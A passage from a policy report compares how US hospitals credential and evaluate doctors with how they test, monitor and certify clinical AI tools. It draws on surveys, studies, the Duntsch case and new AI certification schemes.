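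Doctors can also resign before an investigation formally begins, or take a leave of absence. Even when the law clearly requires a report, the hospital may not send one. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* describes a health system that investigated two surgeons for more than 30 days each, let both resign while on leave, and reported neither. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found that five Veterans Health Administration facilities had not started the process for deciding whether to report seven of their clinicians.

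A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its federal immunity in doctors' lawsuits for three years, but no hospital had lost it by November 2008, according to Levine and Wolfe. The Data Bank also asks hospitals to attest that they have submitted all required reports, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. A hospital that has avoided reporting by keeping every suspension to 29 days can still truthfully attest to this.

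### Reporting a faulty AI system

Telling others about faulty software matters even more than telling them about a bad doctor, because a surgeon works at a few hospitals while the same version of an alert may run at 300. But existing channels for reporting AI systems cover only parts of the problem.

When a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, federal rules require the hospital to tell the manufacturer and the FDA. For a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. Reporting other malfunctions is voluntary, and the rules don't cover tools that are not devices. In Ruth Hale's case, the alert is probably a device and the loss of her kidneys is a serious injury, so her hospital would have to report it if anyone there connected the injury with the low score. Staff could easily blame the infection alone, because when an alert doesn't go off, there is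 nothing on the ward to inspect.

ECRI, a nonprofit that has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972, extended its reporting network to AI in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Anyone who works in healthcare can report a wrong or unsafe output for free and in confidence, even if staff caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and publishes warnings to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard.

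ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, and people cannot report errors to a reporting network if they have not recognised them. The sample is small and probably over-represents people interested in the subject.

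The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting, in which hospitals send reports to an independent body without identifying details. This is a sensible way to protect patients and reassure hospitals that fear lawsuits, but the reports need to name the product and its version. A hospital that learns only that "a sepsis alert" misses surgical patients cannot tell whether its own alert might have the same problem.

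Gag clauses, contract terms that forbid customers to discuss a product's flaws, are another obstacle. A hospital that signs one might discover that an alert misses half the cases it should catch and be unable to warn the next buyer. The American Medical Association opposes payment for systems sold with gag clauses and wants whoever introduces or enforces one to be liable for any resulting harm. A hospital can protect itself by refusing the clause or insisting on an exception for safety reports to regulators, ECRI and other customers.

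Makers of AI devices often have no plan for monitoring their products after sale. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had one. On 30 September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments open until 1 December. It acknowledges that static tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked which measures people use, what triggers closer evaluation, how they respond to a decline in performance, and how they balance expert review with automatic monitoring. The FDA said the document was for discussion and proposed no new requirements. It also covered only devices, which left out much of the decision-support software that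 hospitals use.

The licensing plan by Bressman and his co-authors includes a public database of disciplined models, which is the closest proposal to a data bank for AI. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the database would also list corrective action plans. Patients could search it, unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank.

The list would be only as good as the reports that licensing boards received. A hospital could avoid a report by describing a suspension as maintenance or by letting the contract expire, much as some hospitals let doctors resign to avoid reporting them. A rule requiring hospitals to report every suspension for a safety reason, however short, could prevent some of this. The rule should also carry the record over to the software's replacement, since otherwise a vendor could release version 4.3 and leave the record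 of harm attached to version 4.2.

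## What the record of clinician credentialing shows

American hospitals have checked doctors' qualifications for generations, and since about 2008 they have also had to put doctors through focused and ongoing professional practice evaluation (FPPE and OPPE). There is plenty of evidence that many hospitals carry out parts of this process badly, but little evidence on whether patients are safer when a hospital does it well.

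### What surveyors found in 2025

The Joint Commission carried out 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025 and recorded 65,540 failures to meet a requirement, according to national figures that Vargas presented. Only 1,638 of these failures, from 973 surveys, concerned the medical staff chapter, which covers credentialing, privileging and evaluation. Three of the chapter's ten most cited requirements were about OPPE and two were about FPPE.

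| Step | What surveyors found at hospitals they cited |
|---|---|
| Checking credentials | Licence checks weeks or months late, some of them made only during the survey; Data Bank queries missing, or made after the hospital had granted privileges |
| Setting privileges | No defined training or experience for procedures such as sedation; privileges granted before references or application forms were complete |
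| Staying within privileges | Clinicians giving sedation or joint injections without the privilege; whole groups of contracted radiologists whom the hospital had never credentialed |
| FPPE | No evaluation on file for new clinicians; evaluations begun and never finished; generic forms unrelated to the privileges granted |
| OPPE | No defined process; the same measures for every specialty; reviews every two years where the hospital's own policy promised one every six months |

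The OPPE failures best show whether the evaluation could have worked. Some hospitals judged every clinician by how promptly they completed records, how long their patients stayed and how many were readmitted, with no measures specific to anaesthesia, psychiatry or radiology. A radiologist's readmission rate doesn't show whether she misses tumours. Other hospitals had no figures, only a department chief's opinion or a ticked checklist. At some, the file contained no OPPE data when the doctor's privileges came up for renewal, or only group totals that could not show how one member was doing. A few had used OPPE in place of FPPE, so nobody looked closely at a new clinician's first cases.

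These problems date back to at least 2013, when the trade article *OPPE standards catch some facilities out* called the requirement one of the more straightforward ones but reported that surveyors were finding faults in how facilities met it.

The figures do not show what share of hospitals fail at OPPE or FPPE. The descriptions come from hospitals that surveyors cited, and Vargas gives no count for each requirement. The 973 surveys, 47% of the total, cover every kind of medical staff failure. The most cited requirement was to follow the hospital's own bylaws, and many of those citations were for incomplete patient histories and late signatures. Passing a survey is also limited evidence of a good evaluation, because surveyors check whether a hospital evaluated its surgeon and used relevant data but do not watch the surgeon operate to see whether the hospital's conclusion was right.

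### Whether the evaluations find unfit doctors

The most direct study of OPPE, *The Joint Commission's Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation Process* (Donnelly, Podberesky and colleagues, 2024), looked at 12,854 clinicians in six health organisations. OPPE alone had identified none of them as an outlier. The study estimated OPPE's labour cost at about $50 per clinician, or $78.5 million a year nationally.

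If only one clinician in a thousand had a serious problem, the group would have included about 13. OPPE may have missed them all, or it may have added little because hospitals heard about them first through complaints, incident reports and colleagues. The zero result matters more than the $78.5 million cost, which equals about ten jury awards the size of Jean Frigo's. A process that prevented a few dozen injuries like hers would be good value at that price.

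The study warrants caution because it began with its authors' own experience that OPPE was wasteful, and several of the six organisations mainly treat children. The Joint Commission replied that they had seriously misunderstood the requirement, because each hospital chooses what to measure, according to Radiology Business' *Joint Commission’s Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation process*. The Commission describes the rules fairly, but it also concedes that the quality of the measures depends on the hospital.

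Even good measures are unreliable when there are few cases to count. Suppose 3% of patients normally have a stroke soon after carotid surgery, Dr. Petrie does 30 of these operations a year, and her department investigates any surgeon with three or more strokes in a year. A surgeon with twice the normal stroke rate would reach that limit in only 27% of years, and a surgeon with the normal rate would reach it by chance in 6% of years. An alert that scores every patient in a large hospital produces far more cases, so routine statistics may work better for software than for surgeons.

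A programme in Alberta, Canada, came closer to the intended sequence, in which routine data raises a concern and a focused review follows. Doctors received periodic feedback from several groups of people who dealt with them, and some of the family doctors whose feedback raised concerns then had a visit to their practice. *Family physician practice visits arising from the Alberta Physician Achievement Review* examined 51 reports of these visits. The visitors found problems with medical records in 90% of cases, with the assessment of patients in 76%, and with treatment in 86%. So the feedback was identifying doctors with problems in their clinical work, not just poor manners. But there were no visits to a matching group of doctors with good feedback, so the study can't show how many poor doctors the feedback missed, or how often visitors would find problems in any doctor's practice.

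Research on FPPE is even thinner. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* reports a survey of about 120 physicians, 57% of whom said the process led them to avoid complex cases, while 4% saw benefits. Some respondents wrote that a "sham" review had ended their careers. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey like this, so the percentages probably don't describe doctors in general. Still, FPPE could plausibly discourage doctors from taking complex cases, since a surgeon who knows that colleagues are counting her complications has a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

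Surgical robots are a close parallel to AI because hospitals had to decide who could use a new technology that few people had trained on. Huffman, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Are current credentialing requirements for robotic surgery adequate to ensure surgeon proficiency?*, read the policies of a sample of US hospitals. Most required a training course and a small number of proctored cases. Few described any later check on the surgeon's performance or patients' outcomes, and only 26% limited how long a surgeon could go between robotic cases. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) supports credentialing but acknowledges that no data link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes.

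No published study appears to have compared patients' outcomes with and without FPPE or OPPE, or to have counted how often a first evaluation stops an unfit doctor. The comparison would be hard to make now, because the Joint Commission requires every hospital it accredits to carry out both evaluations.

The Joint Commission could have dropped both evaluations when it halved its hospital requirements in January 2026. It asked whether each requirement was redundant or obsolete and whether the evidence for it was compelling. Its president, Jonathan Perlin, told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul*, that it removed requirements that were not useful enough to justify the effort. It kept both evaluations, presumably because a hospital that never reviews its doctors' work is hard to defend, since neither could have passed a strict test of evidence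 from patient outcomes based on the published research.

### Christopher Duntsch

The best-known recent failure involved Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who moved between hospitals around Dallas. Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (ProPublica, 2018) reports that he finished his training with fewer than 100 operations, while a typical neurosurgery resident does about 1,000. He began operating at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano in 2011. In about two years he operated on fewer than 40 patients in the area and injured 33 of them, two of whom died.

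After Duntsch operated on a friend in early 2012 and left him unable to move his arms or legs, Baylor Plano reviewed Duntsch's work and limited him to minor procedures. His next patient, Kellie Martin, bled to death after a routine back operation. Duntsch resigned that April, and the hospital gave him a letter stating that it had never restricted or suspended his privileges. Because he had left voluntarily after less than 31 days away from operating, the hospital did not have to report him to the Data Bank.

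Dallas Medical Center gave the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch temporary privileges in July 2012 while it was still checking his background. Within days, one patient had a fatal stroke after surgery and another, Mary Efurd, lost much of the use of her legs. He went on operating elsewhere until the Texas Medical Board suspended his licence in June 2013. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

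Duntsch would have passed many of the usual checks. His degrees and residency were genuine, and a query to the Data Bank in July 2012 would have found no reports against him. A hospital would have learned more by asking the residency programme how many operations he had done than by confirming that he had completed it. Local evaluation partly worked, since Baylor Plano had strong evidence against him within a few months. But it did not pass that evidence on, and the next hospital discovered the problem only after he had harmed more patients. Several of his patients sued Baylor Plano, and Texas law required them to prove malice.

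### Accreditation and patients' outcomes

A hospital can qualify for Medicare payments through accreditation by a private body or inspection by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection, using the records of more than four million Medicare patients aged 65 or over.

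Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. That difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. After six common types of surgery, 2.4% died at both. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, 22.4% compared with 23.2%, and patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with a different accreditor.

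Lam's comparison tests what private accreditation adds, not credentialing itself, because state-inspected hospitals must also examine doctors' credentials under the Medicare Conditions. Accreditation added FPPE and OPPE along with many hundreds of other requirements. A study of this kind also would not easily detect the removal of a few dangerous doctors, since one doctor as dangerous as Duntsch at every fiftieth hospital would barely change an average over four million patients.

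A more recent paper, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV, a rival body. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 comparisons on average, so the result is close to no difference.

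Other research is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes from several countries. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five found none, and none concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. In some of the studies, patients were less likely to die at hospitals that complied well with the standards than at those that complied poorly. But well-run hospitals probably both comply with standards and keep more patients alive, so accreditation may not be the cause. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals did better than others on standard measures of care in 2004 and improved more by 2008. Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission, and most of the measures recorded whether staff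 had given the recommended treatment, not how patients fared.

In 2002, two University of Michigan researchers reported that hospitals' Joint Commission scores had no relationship with their Medicare death and complication rates, and the Commission "categorically" rejected the study, according to Relias Media's *Study slams Joint Commission’s approach to measuring quality*.

### Malpractice law and the quality of care

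Justice Work expected the threat of lawsuits to make hospitals examine their own conduct more carefully. The closest tests of that idea concern malpractice law in general. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used the fact that many states switched from comparing doctors with others in the same locality to holding them to a national standard. The switch raised what the law expected where local practice was below the national norm and lowered it where local practice was above the norm.

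Using decades of hospital discharge records, Frakes and Jena found signs that care improved where the law began to require more. They found no sign that it got worse where the law began to require less, or where a state capped the damages that juries could award. This suggests that a higher standard can improve weak practice, while doctors who already do better than the law requires mostly practise as before. In Johnson's case in Wisconsin, the court judged the hospital by what the average hospital does, a standard that puts pressure only on hospitals below the average.

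Later findings are mixed. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common afterwards. They thought this was consistent with hospitals slowly relaxing their standards. A study that followed hospitals for only a year or two after a change in the law could easily miss a gradual effect, which may partly explain the earlier null results, though one study of five states does not settle the question.

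None of this research isolates the effect of negligent credentialing claims, and there appears to be no study of whether hospitals vet doctors better in states that allow them. A study could compare Minnesota with neighbouring states. Utah would be a worse choice because it allowed the claims too briefly for hospitals to change much.

### What the early checks keep out

Studies of working doctors leave out the people whom credentialing kept from working. The 12,854 clinicians in the OPPE study had already completed medical school, licensing examinations, residency and a hospital's checks, and those earlier filters may partly explain the zero. Hospitals do not publish how many applicants they turn down, and nobody can count the impostors who never apply because they expect the hospital to call the medical school they claim to have attended.

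Some credentials predict later conduct. *Effectiveness of Written and Oral Specialty Certification Examinations* tracked which anaesthesiologists later faced action against their medical licences. Those who had passed neither of the specialty's two examinations were about three and a half times as likely to face action as those who had passed both. Those who had passed only the written examination were at about the same risk as those who had passed neither. The oral examination tests judgment and communication, so this is a reason for caution about licensing an AI system on its score in a written test.

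The early filters also explain why hospitals have managed with weak evaluation later on. Most surgeons who reach Dr. Petrie's stage are competent, and a careless chart review of a competent surgeon does no harm. AI systems go through no such filters. If hospitals gave them the OPPE that surveyors often found in 2025, they would be copying the weakest part of the procedure without the filters that make it tolerable.

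### When close evaluation and feedback work

Judging a surgeon's actual work can be very informative. For *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The complication rate was 14.5% for patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for patients of the highest-rated quarter. This is good evidence for the idea behind proctoring, but the raters could study a recording and didn't have to worry about offending a colleague. A senior surgeon watching Dr. Petrie's first eight operations might be less frank.

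A large randomised trial also supports giving surgeons their results. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 20 of 40 French surgical departments to receive quarterly control charts showing their rates of death, intensive care, reoperation and severe complications. These departments put the charts up in their operating rooms and discussed them in team meetings, while the other 20 carried on as usual. Across 155,362 patients, major adverse events fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments that received charts, or one event prevented for every 114 patients.

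The departments had volunteered, so other departments might gain less. Those that followed the programme most closely improved most, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The charts also differed from OPPE in that they described a whole team, and nobody's privileges depended on them. Donnelly and colleagues had argued that OPPE harms safety by using the same data both for learning and for identifying poor performers. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that Stanford's children's hospital has tried to keep the two uses apart, with separate reviews for learning from a case and for judging a clinician's competence.

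*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) describes a less successful American trial, which added weekly statistical monitoring to the ordinary infection surveillance at 29 community hospitals. The new charts led to 74 formal investigations, against 24 from the ordinary method, and the investigators found many more infections in which staff had neglected several precautions. But the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the new monitoring and 0.79 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hospitals that joined the American College of Surgeons' national programme, which sends them their risk-adjusted surgical results, did improve, but so did comparable hospitals that had not joined (Osborne and colleagues, 2015).

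The difference may come from what people did with the figures. The French departments each trained a surgeon and a colleague to run the meetings, and recorded an average of 20 changes to the way they worked. In the American trial, someone else still had to persuade surgical teams to change their habits after a problem was found. An alert is easier to change, because a hospital can adjust its threshold in an afternoon.

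Limiting who may operate has helped in at least one case. In 1989, New York State began collecting risk-adjusted death rates for every surgeon who performed coronary bypass operations, and by 1992 the statewide rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2.5%. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York State* (Hannan, Siu and colleagues, 1995) reports that 27 surgeons who did few of these operations had stopped doing them, some after their hospitals restricted their privileges. About 12% of that group's patients had died, so the patients they would have operated on next were better off with someone else. But those surgeons had treated too few patients to explain most of the statewide fall, and the surgeons who continued also improved. Much of New York's improvement might have happened anyway, since Massachusetts saw a similar fall over the same years without publishing any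 such figures (Ghali and colleagues, 1997).

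## How hospitals vet AI now, and what the new certificates check

Accreditation does not require hospitals to vet AI, so Joint Commission surveys do not produce findings on AI vetting comparable to the 2025 findings on doctors. Most of what researchers know about this vetting comes from questionnaires in which hospitals describe their own practice. Since June 2026, hospitals have been able to apply for a certificate in the responsible use of AI.

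### How many hospitals test their models

Palmieri and colleagues take their figures on how many hospitals test AI from a study that Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her co-authors published in Health Affairs in January 2025. The study used the 2023 edition of an information technology survey that the American Hospital Association sends to hospital chief executives. About 65% of the hospitals that answered, or 1,696, used predictive models connected to their electronic records, Healthcare Dive reported. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked them for bias, for example by comparing how often a model raises false alarms for patients of different races.

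Testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that relied on a model from their record-software vendor tested less. They arguably need local testing more, because a hospital that builds a model has usually seen how it behaves on its own patients. Nong's team suggested that hospitals may skip testing because they lack money or technical staff, underestimate the harm a model could do, see no financial reward, or believe that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

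Hospitals tested their AI models more thoroughly in 2024 than in 2023. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health technology office, compares answers to the same questionnaire in both years. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that had tested at least some of their models barely changed, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in 2024. So the improvement came mostly from hospitals that already tested some models and now tested most of them. Nong's 61% is close to the brief's 63% for the same year, so it probably also counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

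The averages hide large differences. The table shows the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested or monitored all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
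| All others | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record software | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. The three-point fall among independent hospitals could easily be chance, since fewer than 200 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive AI. But there is no sign that they improved as system members did.

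Part of the gap may come from the question's wording, which asks about tests using data from "your hospital or health system". A 30-bed hospital in a 20-hospital chain can truthfully answer yes if the chain tested its sepsis alert at its largest hospital. That is better than no test, but the small hospital's patients and laboratory may be quite different from the largest hospital's.

The questionnaire has other limits. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, though the researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals nationally. One person, typically the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital. The question doesn't cover how many cases the hospital used, what it found or what it did next, so a hospital that read 2,000 charts and one that skimmed 30 alerts would give the same answer.

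Fifteen percent of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% said the same about bias. Since 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, only about 3% said they had tested none. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the person who knows most about a hospital's technology ought to know whether its sepsis alert works there. Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one party was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Each party may assume that another has done the evaluation, as happened at Misericordia.

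In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the 2024 answers, including those from hospitals whose predictive models run outside the record system. About 47% of the hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, checked them for bias and monitored them after launch. About 33% had done none of the three for most of their models.

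### Generative AI

Published figures on testing generative AI lag behind its adoption in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. Note-writing tools were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. About a third used generative AI to write discharge summaries, and a similar share had a chatbot for patients.

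The share of hospitals using AI tools connected to the electronic record nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The article says the rate more than doubled, but it compares the 32% with the 77%, which also counts tools not connected to the record. The increase was slightly larger than hospitals had planned. In 2024, another 25% expected to start using such tools within a year, which would have brought the share to about 56%.

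The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they had evaluated on their own data. No national results for that question appear to be public yet. The answers may also be hard to interpret, because the questionnaire gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy, and a discharge summary that saves a doctor time can still list the wrong dose.

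Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of generative AI in 2024 with how those hospitals tested their predictive models. Among hospitals that did all three kinds of check on most of their models, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Among those that did only one kind, 61% already used it. More careful hospitals may have waited until they knew how to test the new tools. But only 28% of hospitals that did none of the checks used generative AI.

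In a smaller 2026 survey, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS questioned 25 health system executives. Of these, 92% said that their organisations evaluate other companies' AI tools before using them, but the methods varied widely, as Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor and required managers to sign off on the results, while others only tried the tool in a limited pilot. Fewer than half had a separate data environment for testing, according to Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*. Without one, a hospital may find it difficult to run a new tool on old records before connecting it to live ones. The survey shows that hospitals answering "yes" on the larger questionnaire can do very different amounts of testing, though 25 executives are too few to give reliable national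 percentages.

Committees seem to be spreading quickly. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, nearly 70% of finance chiefs said their organisation had some governance structure for AI, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. Setting up a committee is much easier than reading charts, and a finance chief is more likely to know whether a committee exists than whether anyone is reading charts.

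### The 2025 guidance, element by element

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced that it would work with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) on playbooks, tools and a certification programme. Their guidance followed in September. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical tools and also administrative ones, such as software for billing and scheduling. It has seven elements:

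1. **Policies and governance.** The hospital should have a formal structure for choosing and overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and should regularly update its board. It can use an existing committee.
2. **Privacy and transparency.** The hospital should protect patients' data, explain its use of AI to patients and staff, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care. It should obtain consent "where and when relevant".
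3. **Data security.** The hospital should encrypt patient data, restrict access, look for weaknesses and plan for breaches. Its contracts should limit what vendors can do with the data and let the hospital audit them.
4. **Quality monitoring.** Before buying, the hospital should ask how the vendor tested the tool and whether it would tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After launch, the hospital should test the tool regularly, compare its output with known answers, and report errors to its leaders and the vendor.
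5. **Blinded reporting.** The hospital should report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, through existing channels where possible.
6. **Risk and bias.** The hospital should ask vendors about known limitations, find out whether anyone has tested the tool on the kinds of patients it will serve, and look for bias both before and after launch.
7. **Training.** Staff should learn how to use each tool and what its limits are, and the hospital should consider general education about AI.

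Palmieri and colleagues point out that the guidance relies on words such as "appropriate" and "relevant", which leave the hard questions about patients' consent unanswered. Doctors don't normally ask permission for each device they use, and it is unclear whether every radiology report would need a notice about AI.

The parts about testing have the same problem. Palmieri and colleagues summarise the guidance as recommending validation on local patients before launch, but it only tells hospitals to make sure that algorithms are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". A hospital could argue that it complied by letting the vendor adjust the alert threshold, without measuring how many cases the alert then missed. The guidance doesn't say how many cases a test needs or what result is good enough. It also lets hospitals get monitoring resources from vendors, including ready-made dashboards,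 so Ruth Hale's hospital could have relied on the company that advertised the 80% figure to report whether it was true.

The data security section is much more concrete. It calls for hospitals to encrypt all patient data in storage and in transit, which an auditor can verify fairly quickly. The difference is partly unavoidable, because the guidance covers everything from sepsis alerts to appointment scheduling and no single pass mark would suit them all. The guidance also describes itself as an initial, high-level document and promises more detail in the playbooks.

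Some of its advice on monitoring is good. It recommends that hospitals check tools more often the closer they are to patient care, and that they set up a channel for vendors to announce updates, so that an update can prompt an unscheduled check. Hospitals that did this would catch many of the version changes that make earlier test results outdated.

### The Joint Commission's certificate

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on 1 June 2026, a week after CHAI released its playbooks on AI governance. The certification is voluntary and open to US hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI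 in Healthcare Certification*, so hospitals that use another accreditor can apply.

The standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and evaluating safety and performance, and education and training. Privacy and data security, which were separate elements in the guidance, appear to fall under data management. Blinded reporting no longer has its own area. The programme "does not validate or certify individual products or tools", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

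That limit is reasonable, since the Joint Commission would need very different staff to test software, and it does not validate surgeons either. But the certificate therefore describes an organisation, and a certified hospital can run a poor sepsis alert just as an accredited hospital can employ a poor surgeon. In a statement reported in 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*, Joint Commission president Jonathan Perlin called the certification a "blueprint for safely and appropriately using AI". Patients who see the certificate could easily think that someone has tested the hospital's AI.

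How much the certificate is worth depends on how far a reviewer looks into the hospital's files. Suppose that Hale's hospital applied, and a reviewer chose the sepsis alert as an example:

- The reviewer might ask for the policy, and find a page stating that the hospital tests every alert on its own patients.
- The reviewer might then ask for the test, and find a report on 2,000 old admissions.
- The reviewer might read the report, see that the alert caught only 40% of sepsis cases after surgery, and ask why it was still running on the surgical wards.

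Only the last of these would have helped Hale. A hospital could pass the first with a template from the internet.

The first health system to earn the certificate was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, which announced it on 29 July, 58 days after the launch. A summary in the announcement, labelled "AI generated", lists what the certification reviews as AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The announcement adds that the health system evaluates and monitors its tools for safety, performance, risks and bias. Its medical informatics chief told Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, that it had been refining its AI governance for years. The first certificate therefore seems to recognise arrangements that already existed, and it can't show whether certification improves less prepared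 hospitals.

### URAC and the College of Radiology

URAC, an independent accreditor of health care organisations, launched an AI accreditation for developers and users in 2025. In August 2026 it announced its first three awards, none of them to a hospital (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The recipients were Guidehealth, which runs platforms for managing the health of groups of patients; RediMinds, an AI consulting firm that also works on resolving payment disputes; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy company.

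URAC examines how an organisation manages AI in its daily work, including risk management, continuous monitoring and openness about its algorithms. The review led RediMinds to write formal policies on "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, and to restrict what data employees can enter into public language models. These changes are useful, and they are also the kind an outside reviewer can most easily confirm from documents.

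The American College of Radiology announced the newest scheme on 2 December 2026. It will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A specialist scheme has an advantage over a general one because AI image readers do similar jobs at every site, and radiologists can judge whether a bleed marked by the AI is real. The College could in principle ask every facility for the same measurements.

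The table compares the schemes on the steps from the Hale's hospital example. The entries for the three certificates are based on what the accreditors and the press said at launch, so the detailed standards may clarify some of the points marked unclear.

| Scheme | Checks that a policy exists | Checks that local testing was done | Checks the results of that testing | Can withdraw the certificate |
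|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, 2025 | Recommends policies but checks nothing | Recommends tuning or testing on local data | Sets no pass mark | Issues no certificate |
| Joint Commission certification, 2026 | Yes, under governance | Covers monitoring and evaluation; depth unclear | Unclear; does not validate products | Unclear |
| URAC accreditation, first awards 2026 | Yes, including risk management | Covers continuous monitoring; local tests unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
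| College of Radiology accreditation, pilots in 2027 | Yes, under governance | Covers deployment and monitoring; local tests unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

All three certificates cover monitoring, so a reviewer would have grounds to ask for test results. But an accreditor that says it examines governance, safeguards and processes has not promised to look at sensitivity figures. The last column also matters, because if an alert's performance collapses a month after the review, patients and buyers won't learn that from a certificate that lasts until the next scheduled review.

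### What thorough vetting takes

Besides its monitoring plan, Stanford Health Care has published its process for deciding whether to adopt an AI system. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes an assessment that starts with an ethical review. The data science team then simulates how useful the tool would be given what staff could do with its output, projects its costs, checks that the hospital's systems can run it, and plans the launch and monitoring. The simulation accounts for staff capacity, which accuracy tests miss. For example, an alert that flags 50 patients a day is of little use to a team that can visit only ten.

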